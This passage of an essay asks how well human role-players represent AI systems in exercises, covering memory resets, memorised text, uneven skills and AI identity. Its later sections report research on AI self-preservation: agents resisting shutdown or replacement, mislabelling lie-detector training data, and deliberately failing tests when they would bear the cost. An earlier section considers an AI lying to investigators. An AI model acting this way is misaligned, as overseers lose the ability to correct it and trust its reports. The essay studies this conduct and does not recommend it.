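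The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. In a slightly earlier count, Ought recorded 281 turns, or about seven per problem. The average problem therefore got about 70 minutes of work. One person spending that long on each problem might have solved many of them.

Some relays went well. Three players solved a problem called Prize Strings by building on each other's work. On another problem, the players' answer after 13 attempts was off by only one hundred-millionth, but the problem still counted as unsolved. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the program failed to record that the first digit had been used. No player managed to understand the program well enough in ten minutes to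 find the mistake.

One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that on a few problems it took the whole turn to read what others had tried. The same player did much better when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as finding a fast way to test whether a number is prime. If catching up takes *r* minutes of each ten-minute turn, a problem that needs *T* minutes of useful work takes *T*/(10 − *r*) turns. An hour of work with six minutes of catching up per turn takes 15 turns, or two and a half hours. Once catching up takes all ten minutes, the players never finish, however many join.

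Players gradually found ways to lessen this problem. They labelled their notes so that others could skip parts, crossed out dead ends and listed next steps. Ought found it useful to spend part of a turn preparing for the next player, to write tests for parts of the program, and to separate tasks that were ready to do from those that still needed working out. People usually needed several turns to learn to work this way, because they had to stop trying to make as much progress as they could themselves.

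Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions of a related experiment in which groups answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants split each question into smaller ones and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way. Ought concluded that such short time limits made people frantic, and that it might be better to limit how much text passes between participants.

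The relay does not show how much less efficient people are when they cannot remember earlier work. It had no controlled comparison with people working alone, most players had little practice, and the group spread its time over too many problems. Some players might not have been able to solve these puzzles under any conditions. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of problem.

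This setup reproduces several features of a reset AI's situation. No new player knows what happened before, so nobody has to pretend. The player depends entirely on the notes and inherits any mistakes in them. An AI agent that picks up a half-finished program from an earlier instance is in the same position.

But new people also differ from one another, while reset instances have the same weights. A gifted mathematician might follow a beginner in the relay, and either might notice something the other would miss. People also read far more slowly than a model, which can take in a ten-page document in seconds, so the relay probably exaggerates how much of a ten-minute turn an AI would spend catching up after a reset. The players could also use what they had learned about writing good notes on later problems. A reset instance could do that only if its training or instructions had covered how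 to write them.

Each new person can also make only one attempt without remembering an earlier one. To imitate 500 reset attempts at the bank's software, an organiser would need 500 people of about equal skill who had not spoken to one another.

### Books in the weights

People forget the wording of most things they read, and models also fail to retain the wording of most of their training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books was stored in 14 models whose weights are public. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

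Even a probability that low suggests memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to produce an exact continuation otherwise. If a model gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested the models on books published after their training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

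Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984* and almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that it would continue exactly at least half the time covered 43% of the Harry Potter book. Given only the book's first few words, it wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the whole text. But most models had memorised hardly any of most books. By the same 50% measure, Llama had memorised only 0.12% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, although the novel was in its training data.

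Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that this also happens in commercial products. In 2025, they gave models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the plain request. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, yielded 10% or less. A model may therefore have memorised more text than its ordinary behaviour suggests, because developers train models not to recite some of it.

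*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found that larger models generally memorised more. It also looked for passages that a model would reproduce with a few small changes, which tests of exact wording miss. For one passage in *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had no chance of appearing, but a version with at most five small changes had an 86% chance. Changes that small matter little to someone reading the novel, but a single changed word in a contract can affect who has to pay.

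The amount of text an AI can recite is daunting for a role-player, but the unevenness of its recall may be harder to act. Many Muslims memorise the whole Quran, which has about as many words as the first Harry Potter book, but this usually takes years. Even a player with such a memory would not know that the AI should be able to recite *1984* but not *Sandman Slim*. Most scenarios don't depend on novels, though. A confidential treaty draft will not have been in the training data, so it only matters whether the draft is in the AI's context window.

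### Finding things in a long document

A model has access to every word of a document in its context window, but it can still use the document less well than a person would, as GPT-4 seemed to do in the New York debates.

In the simplest test of long-context use, researchers hide one odd sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. Early models with long context windows tended to miss facts in the middle of their input. Leading models are now good at finding a single planted sentence, even among hundreds of thousands of words. A question is harder if it shares no words with the passage that answers it, or if the model has to combine many scattered passages. Noticing that something is missing is also hard, because there is no passage to find.

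Small error rates add up in this kind of work. Suppose a model correctly handles each relevant clause in a contract 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a question depends on 30 clauses, the model will handle all of them correctly only about 55% of the time. An organiser therefore can't use a good score on the planted-sentence test to predict how well an AI would review a whole contract.

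Models and people also tend to fail in different ways. A lawyer who read the contract yesterday may remember that something was odd about the notice period, but not whether it was 30 days or 45. A model may quote the 45-day period exactly but overlook a clause near the end that cancels it. A searchable copy would help the role-player find the exact wording, but only if they remember that there is something to search for.

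Text in the context window can also help a model recall what is in its weights, much as people sometimes need the first line of a song to remember the second. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama longer extracts, up to 800 tokens, it could continue more passages word for word. Even with the longest extracts, it still failed to reproduce many passages from books in its training data.

### One contract, five meetings

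Suppose a person plays an AI that negotiates a 60-page supply contract over five meetings. The operator resets the real AI after each meeting and reloads the contract before the next. At the first meeting, the supplier claims that another buyer will sign by Friday. Friday passes and there is no other buyer.

| What might matter later | Role-player | Instance reset each time | Instance that keeps notes |
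| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier was bluffing | Remembers | Does not know | Knows, if the notes mention it |
| The notice period is 45 days | May remember roughly | Can quote the clause | Can quote the clause |
| What the AI side offered at the first meeting | Remembers roughly | Does not know | Knows exactly, if the notes include it |
| The supplier hesitated before naming a price | May remember | Does not know | Probably does not know |

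The role-player will be suspicious the next time the supplier mentions another buyer, while the reset system could fall for the same bluff at all five meetings. But the system could immediately correct the supplier about the notice period, a mistake the role-player might let pass. People watching the role-play would therefore worry too much about the AI misreading the contract and too little about a supplier who has worked out that it doesn't remember earlier meetings.

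The same difference matters when the AI is the one lying. In a safety exercise, a player who invents a story in the first interview will remember it in the second. A reset instance with no transcript has to invent one again. It might invent the same story, because it has the same weights, but an investigator who asks many times in slightly different ways has a good chance of getting contradictions. A human player could therefore make such an AI look harder to catch than it would be.

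If the AI keeps full transcripts, the exercise has the opposite error. The instance can check every word it told the investigator before it answers, but the human player has to rely on memory and may get something wrong. An organiser who doesn't say whether the AI has transcripts can't tell which error the exercise contains.

A role-player who improves from one meeting to the next would imitate an AI that learns by changing its weights more closely than an AI that starts from nothing each time. But when a role-player learns to recognise the supplier's bluff, nobody else does, whereas a developer could copy an AI's updated weights to every instance and have 10,000 AI negotiators recognising the bluff the next morning.

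## Skills that do not rise together

If a human negotiator could recite a 60-page contract word for word, the people across the table would probably assume she was also hard to bluff. That is a sensible guess about a person, because people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, but it is a much worse guess about an AI system.

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern across many tests and populations, and that a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists call this factor *g*, for general intelligence. They disagree about whether it is a real mental capacity or a summary of many overlapping ones, but either way it helps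 predict what a person can do.

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range these figures imply. Someone two standard deviations above average on the first test, roughly the top 2%, will on average be one standard deviation above average on the second. This person has about a 0.4% chance of being in the bottom tenth on the second test, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated.

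Correlations only describe how people rank against one another. Adults also share basic abilities that hardly anybody thinks to test. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that employers choose among candidates by expertise and experience, and assume that all of them can follow a conversation and see what is in front of them. Prunty and colleagues argue that nobody can take these abilities for granted in an AI system.

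The word "jagged" for AI's uneven skills goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Models have changed so much since 2023 that the tasks are now mainly of historical interest.

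### The profile in late 2026

AI systems have helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. In the same month, Anthropic reported results on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance jobs. Claude Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of the projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

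The index compares the model with whichever professional did each job. A single freelancer who attempted all the projects would presumably match few of those professionals, so the second result doesn't show that the model is worse than a person at freelance work. But systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis still fail at most of these jobs, which would surprise anyone who expected skills to rise together.

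Some researchers break performance down by ability instead of by job. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard psychological theory of human abilities to propose a definition of artificial general intelligence: AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Prunty and colleagues have since estimated eight abilities for each of six models, using about 19,500 test questions. Two language models rated how much of each ability every question required, and the researchers then worked out which ability levels best explained each model's right and wrong answers.

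All six models were strongest in factual knowledge, social understanding and language, and weakest in planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects. The average estimate was 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for keeping track of objects, on a scale where each extra point means coping with questions about 2.7 times as difficult. The models differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Newer models have overtaken all six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, was already well ahead of the others in planning. The estimates can't be compared with human scores, because Prunty and colleagues tested no people and did not put the eight abilities on a common scale.

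An uneven system can fail more often than its average ability suggests. Let the margin, *m*, be the amount by which a system's level in an ability exceeds what a task demands. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the average margin determines how likely the system is to succeed. Prunty and colleagues mostly use a different rule, in which the weakest ability counts most. Leaving out a constant, it is

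*z* = −ln(average of e^(−*m*) over the abilities the task needs)

and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

In an invented example, a task needs two abilities. One system has a margin of 0.5 in both, and another has margins of 3 and −2, which also average 0.5. If strengths make up for weaknesses, each system succeeds 62% of the time. If the weakest ability counts most, the even system still succeeds 62% of the time, but the uneven one succeeds only 21% of the time. A role-player with even skills and the same average as the uneven system would then succeed about three times as often. Prunty and colleagues chose the weakest-ability rule because it worked better in simulations, but they have not yet checked whether real tasks follow it.

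### Easy for people, hard for models

People still beat models at some ordinary tasks. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), released on 13 November, is a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Su and colleagues kept a question only if all three people who answered it independently got it right. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models they tested, but it solved only 65.6% of the questions, even with three tries at each. It also had the best result on counting questions, at 27.5%. Su and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or any Claude model, so the current best score may be higher.

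They also removed questions that models found too easy. The test therefore shows that some questions are hard for models but not for people, but not how often a model would meet one in ordinary work. The perfect human score also results from selection. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar point about a set of abstract puzzles on which people officially score 100%. That figure means at least two people, out of the nine or ten who typically tried each puzzle, solved at least part of it. The essay's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems. A role-player is one person, so the relevant comparison is with what one person can do.

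*Humanity's First Exam* allows roughly that comparison. Kelly and colleagues wrote short questions that ought to be easy for anyone, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each question with pen and paper but no calculator or internet. On the 136 questions that passed all the checks, individual people were right 90.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on these questions and close variants, and 11 other models also scored above 90.8%.

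Kelly and colleagues made their test harder for models by choosing questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and easier for people by dropping questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. The best models still outscored the people. A role-player would therefore make more mistakes than the best models even on a test of simple tasks, but on different questions.

Before the hardest questions were dropped, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. Models showed the opposite order, scoring 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision. The two groups' scores cover different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects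 and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions may explain part of this reversal. Where models are strong, it takes a harder question to make one fail, and people are likely to get that question wrong too. Human accuracy would then look low in the categories where models do best.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, avoided this problem by using puzzles that both people and models could solve reliably. They gave 100 puzzles of five types to people recruited online and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and measured difficulty by how long people took and how many tokens the models used to reason. Puzzles that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models, with correlations between −0.51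 and −0.32 depending on the model. Making 24 from four given numbers was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model. Finding the shortest path through a maze was the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

Within a single type of puzzle, however, the puzzles that took people longer usually took models longer too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. A role-player may therefore be good at predicting which of two mazes will be harder for the target system, but poor at predicting whether a maze will be harder for it than a sum. Because there were only five types of puzzle, the negative overall correlation depends heavily on the arithmetic and the mazes.

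### One factor that explains almost everything

Studies of many models seem to contradict this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6%. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five tests. All three figures are higher than the 40% to 60% typical of people. If the same reasoning applies to models as to people, a model that is excellent at mathematics should seldom be poor at anything else, and jaggedness should be minor.

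The correlations are real, but they do not measure the shape of the profile relative to people. The invented scores below show why.

| | Competition mathematics | Reading clocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% |
| Model C | 80% | 30% |
| Typical adult | 10% | 90% |

Across the three models, the correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all of the variation. Yet every model is far better than the adult at mathematics and far worse at reading clocks. Adding 50 percentage points to every model's clock score would remove most of the gap with the adult but leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation doesn't reflect how the models differ from people because that difference is in the models' average score on each test, which we subtract when we calculate a correlation.

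Likewise, *g* lets us infer that a strong mathematician is probably better than the average person at reading clocks, but we can conclude that she reads them well only because the average adult does.

A high correlation across models is therefore compatible with a jagged profile that most models share. The evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that such a shared profile exists. Difficulty for one model had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.88 with difficulty for another, even though the models came from three companies. For all of the models, difficulty differed from difficulty for people. The six models that Prunty and colleagues profiled also differed much more in overall level than in the shape of their profiles.

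The general factor may also be weaker than these percentages suggest. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so mixing models of different ages makes any two tests look related. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The five tests covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and none involved counting objects in a picture. A wider range of tests might well show a weaker factor.

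Krakauer also looked for specialised skills by removing the general factor from the scores on the five tests and correlating what was left. The average correlation was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that the general factor had been masking trade-offs between groups of skills. But the five tests contributed almost equally to the factor, so what is left after removing it must sum to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that sum to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25, so Krakauer's result is about what one would expect even without special trade-offs.

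The general factor is still useful to somebody planning a role-play. It suggests that a model stronger than today's will probably be better at most things, including those today's models do badly, but it doesn't show that the stronger model will be weak at the same things as a person.

### Gaps that close within months

The weak spots keep disappearing, which is a better reason to doubt that jaggedness matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) illustrated jagged intelligence with a model that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Several other well-known gaps have since narrowed quickly.

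ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules. People can solve all of them. The Decoder reported at the launch in March 2026 that every leading model scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. In the higher-scoring set-up, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

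The scoring changed in between, but this accounts for little of the improvement. A model's score on each level depends on the human benchmark's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, so a model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. The benchmark was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made some scores depend too much on luck. The newer benchmark is the median player who finished the level. If the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, a score of 1% becomes 4%, still far below 62.7%.

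Scores on the Remote Labor Index have changed almost as much. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched professionals on 2.5% of the projects. Kelly and colleagues also report results for successive versions of the same models. Their strictest measure counts a group of four similar questions as solved only if the model answers every question correctly on all four attempts.

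| Model | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 21 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 19 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8 points |

Both companies roughly halved the gap between the two skills with these updates. A list of weaknesses in a role-player's instructions could therefore be out of date before the game is played. In a scenario set several years ahead, the AI may have no skills below human level. Its skills could still be uneven, with some slightly above human level and others far above it, but the role-player would no longer need to hide any of their own abilities and would only be unable to match the AI's.

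Models that match human accuracy can still make different mistakes from people. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did better than the average young adult. But some models favoured one answer more strongly than any person did, and the models' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

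The profile also depends on how an operator runs a model. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came largely from memory. In the first set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and in the second, the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Effort settings can also change which skill is stronger. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon solved 66.8% of the vision groups and 55.1% of the mathematics groups on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure. At high effort, it solved 69.9% and 97.5%. A role-player therefore needs to know how a model is run, as well as which model it is, to know what it is good at.

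### An expert who is told to make mistakes

Suppose a hospital wants to try out a planned AI system to manage its medicine stocks. The system will look at photographs of the shelves, work out what to order and answer pharmacists' messages. The trial's organisers expect it to be brilliant at planning, so they ask a mathematician who specialises in logistics to play it.

One photograph shows 23 boxes of insulin, two of them half hidden behind the others. The mathematician counts them correctly and notices that they are next to a radiator. She warns the pharmacist that the insulin may have spoiled, then spends 40 minutes on an ordering plan for the week. The real system might finish a better plan in one minute, but base it on 22 boxes and not mention the radiator. If asked, it would immediately explain that heat damages insulin.

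The organisers chose her for her expertise, but she also brought common sense. They could not have found a mathematician of her ability who was unable to count boxes, because in people these skills go together. She therefore plans less well than the AI she is playing, but is better at noticing what matters in a photograph. Staff who watch her may decide to check the AI's plans carefully and trust its stock counts, when they should probably do the opposite.

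The organisers realise this and ask her to make some mistakes. She decides that a computer would be literal-minded, so she pretends to miss a pharmacist's sarcasm. This may well be the wrong weakness to imitate, because the models that Prunty and colleagues tested were relatively strong in social understanding. But *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists understanding people's minds and feelings among the things that are difficult for current models. Prunty and colleagues also warn that models can pass tests of social understanding by recognising familiar examples, so the mathematician could not settle the question by looking up a test score.

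She also gets the number of boxes wrong in every photograph, because someone who is bad at counting is usually bad at it in general. Models tend to fail more selectively. When one of the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' study failed anywhere in a group of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and got the other three right on all six attempts. Different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though a person might see no important difference between it and the others.

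Even the honest mistakes of a person playing an AI would differ from an AI's. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty that never existed, three named a real one. Three of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. People's mistakes on harder problems also follow patterns. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), Ahn, Do and colleagues gave visual puzzles to 260 people and found that those who failed often gave exactly the same wrong answer, presumably because they had misunderstood the rule in the same way. Models make some similar mistakes, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle after someone has changed a crucial detail. But about three quarters of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study came from misreading an image, often by miscounting or by misjudging a position or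 direction.

People and AI systems may also respond differently to their own mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that people can recover from errors because they monitor how a task is going and notice when something is off. If the mathematician writes down 19 boxes and the next delivery doesn't fit on the shelf, she will find it hard not to question her count. To play a system that lacks this habit, she would have to keep planning around a number she no longer trusts.

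Staff who practise with her will quickly learn that the counts are unreliable and start checking them. The real system might always count correctly on three of four similar photographs and always miscount on the fourth. Someone who checks one of the four at random would then have a three-in-four chance of finding nothing wrong.

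## No lasting self: what the role-player brings along

The mathematician who plays the hospital's stock system has a life outside the trial. The pharmacists will remember her mistakes, and she may want to work with them again next year. The software she represents might run as 40 instances in one morning, each placing a single order and then stopping, with no career or reputation to protect.

### Memory without a self, and a self without memory

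Lacking a lasting self is different from lacking memory, though the two may look alike because an instance that knows nothing of yesterday has no past to care about. Someone can remain the same person with very little memory. A man with severe amnesia may not recall his wedding, but he is still married, still owes the money he borrowed, and will be the one in pain if he breaks his leg tomorrow.

An AI instance can have notes about earlier work even when it is unclear whether it did that work. Suppose an instance negotiates a contract on Monday and saves notes. On Tuesday, the operator loads them into two new instances of the same model and one instance of another company's model. All three can report what happened on Monday, but there may be no answer to which one is Monday's negotiator.

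*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) contrasts two philosophical accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke's account requires remembering one's earlier thoughts and experiences. Derek Parfit's requires only an overlapping chain of psychological links, such as a lasting belief or an intention that someone later carries out. A childhood fear you have forgotten can still be such a link if it makes you avoid ledges today.

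In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit also imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, so that two people wake up with the same memories and character. They can't both be the original person, because then they would be the same person as each other. Choosing one of them would be arbitrary. But it would also be strange to say the original person had died, since that person would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which can branch, rather than identity.

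Splitting a person in two is still a thought experiment, but an operator can split an AI by loading one saved conversation into two instances.

### What "the AI" could refer to

In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees that share one root system. Whether Pando is one organism or 47,000 depends on why you want to know. Kulveit thinks the same is true of AI, and lists several candidates for the individual, including a single conversation, the weights, a family of successive models and a trained character such as Claude. People in AI safety probably mean the weights most often, for example when they ask whether a model could copy itself out of a data centre. A character might outlast its weights, since developers could probably recreate it fairly well by training a different model on enough examples.

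The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's record, not to an abstract model or to an instance on particular hardware.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting companion behind a chatbot. Ten exchanges in one conversation might run in ten different data centres, with only the text carrying over. Birch compares this to seeing a new doctor who has read the previous doctor's notes. Keeling and Street reply that two instances of one model are more like two doctors with identical memories and dispositions, which would presumably be enough for continuity. They concede that this answer helps less when a product sends some questions to a smaller model.

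They therefore also argue that the character emerges from the exchange between user and model and is not inside any model. In their view, the character is real if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation more efficiently than describing the computation does. They call this view plausible, not proven, and take no position on whether such characters are conscious.

In one example, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Although you can predict a lot by asking what the queen wants, Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because Roberta's and Callum's minds explain the game more simply and reliably. By the same reasoning, an AI played by a person has no mind of its own. Knowing that the player is tired, or hopes to impress the official across the table, will help predict what "the AI" does next.

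The candidates matter because the same event can end one and leave another untouched.

| Event | Weights | One instance | Conversation | Trained character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new instance takes over the conversation | Survive | Ends | Continues | Survives |
| The user ends the conversation and deletes the record | Survive | Ends | Ends | Survives |
| The company recreates the character in a new model and deletes the old weights | End | Ends | Could continue | Survives |
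| The company trains the model to have a different character | Change | Ends | Unclear | Ends |

A facilitator who announces that "the company is shutting the AI down" could mean any of these. The role-player will probably think of death, because that is what being shut down would mean for a person.

### Why a role-player might protect the AI too much

The argument that role-players will misrepresent how an AI responds to being stopped has three premises.

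1. A role-player has one life, one reputation and a future to protect.
2. People draw on this experience when they decide how a character would respond to a threat.
3. Stopping an instance normally leaves the weights, the other instances and the trained character intact.

If all three are true, a role-player may treat an event as a total loss when the target system would lose little or nothing. The player's self-protective choices are then poor evidence of what the system would do, though the system might still resist being stopped.

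The second premise is the easiest to doubt, since nobody at the table is in danger. But a player whose AI is shut down in round two may have nothing to do until the game ends. That gives the player a reason to resist shutdown that no real AI would have. Players may also imitate the machines that fight to stay on in many films. The third premise doesn't apply if the company deletes every copy of the weights.

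### Models learn from people

One reply is that an AI may act as if it had a human self because it learned from human writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a person with a vulnerable body and a finite life. A model that continues such text may therefore produce what a person would say under threat. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

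Shanahan and colleagues think that when an AI plays a character who wants to survive, nobody is there to be afraid, but they find this only slightly reassuring. If the AI can send emails or move money, the consequences are as real as if the AI itself wanted to survive. The training text also contains many stories about AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.

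*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports some evidence for this explanation. Longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained how the models could describe themselves reduced it in most. The paper interprets this to mean that a longer context makes human talk about survival a more likely continuation. However, the experiment measured only what the models wrote, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

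If models do imitate people in this way, a person is a better stand-in for an AI than the three premises imply. But it is less clear what the model's character would try to save, a choice that a person who fears death doesn't have to make. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the character might protect certain data centres, the processes serving all current users, the single instance in the conversation, or a saved state that somebody could restore later.

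### Any goal is a reason to keep running

The other reply is that an AI that has been stopped cannot finish its task, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being stopped. This argument doesn't depend on human text or on any sense of self. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it from a 2008 paper by Omohundro to later mathematical results. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that when shutdown is permanent, avoiding it is the best policy on average for most goals, because shutdown rules out every other outcome.

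In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a game in which an AI can act at once or first let a person decide whether to switch it off. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI is certain that its action is worth 10 to the person, who makes the right decision 90% of the time. Letting the person decide is worth only 9, so the AI has a reason to disable the switch. Now suppose the AI thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 4, so the AI should leave the switch alone.

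This is the stronger of the two replies, because it would apply even to an AI that had never read anything written by a human. But it gives the AI a reason to protect the goal, not itself. If an identical copy will take over and do the work equally well, an AI that cares only about the goal loses nothing by stopping. So even if this reply is correct, a role-player who fights to prevent such a handover misrepresents the AI.

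### When an agent learns that it will be stopped

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios, for 6,944 episodes in all. In a typical scenario, a simulated person brings the agent a problem, and the agent discovers that solving it will get the agent shut down or restricted. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. In one example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report errors in its own dose checks. Zhang and colleagues counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the reason. They used AI judges to rate the agents' behaviour and applied fixed rules to the tool records to check whether the necessary step had happened.

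Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, and in 70% of those, the step never happened. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. An organiser who tells a player that "the AI wants to survive" would therefore mislead them about some current models but not others.

The results give some support to both replies. Among the cases of self-preservation, agents cited their own fate in 37%, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. The reasons agents gave may not be the real ones, but different changes affected how often they gave each one. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases that cited the agent's own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while those that cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent,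 cases that cited the task fell by roughly half, while those that cited the agent's own fate did not change.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the cost.

| Situation | Rate when the agent would bear the cost | Rate in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabels examples used to train a lie detector | 21% if the detector will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a human employee |
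| Gives wrong answers on purpose in a test | 24% if a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
| Resists a cost cut | 51% if it removes the agent | 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

In the first two pairs, the agent's own fate made a clear difference. In the third, agents resisted at least as much when they had nothing to lose. Another pair also fits the argument from goals. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.

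Resistance also varied with the kind of request. Agents resisted most often (69%) when asked to give up access or computing power, while requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types. A person would presumably find deletion much more alarming than losing a password, so a role-player guided by that intuition might resist different requests than the agents did. This comparison is a guess, however, because Zhang and colleagues tested no people.

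Earlier experiments were harder to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two of them and found consistent but weak evidence of self-preservation. In one, a harmful action was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given. The paired scenarios partly address this concern by keeping the decision the same and changing only the person or system it affects, but the setting is still artificial. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models, and two of them described almost every episode as a test, though they still showed self-preservation.

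### What happens when you tell a model what it is

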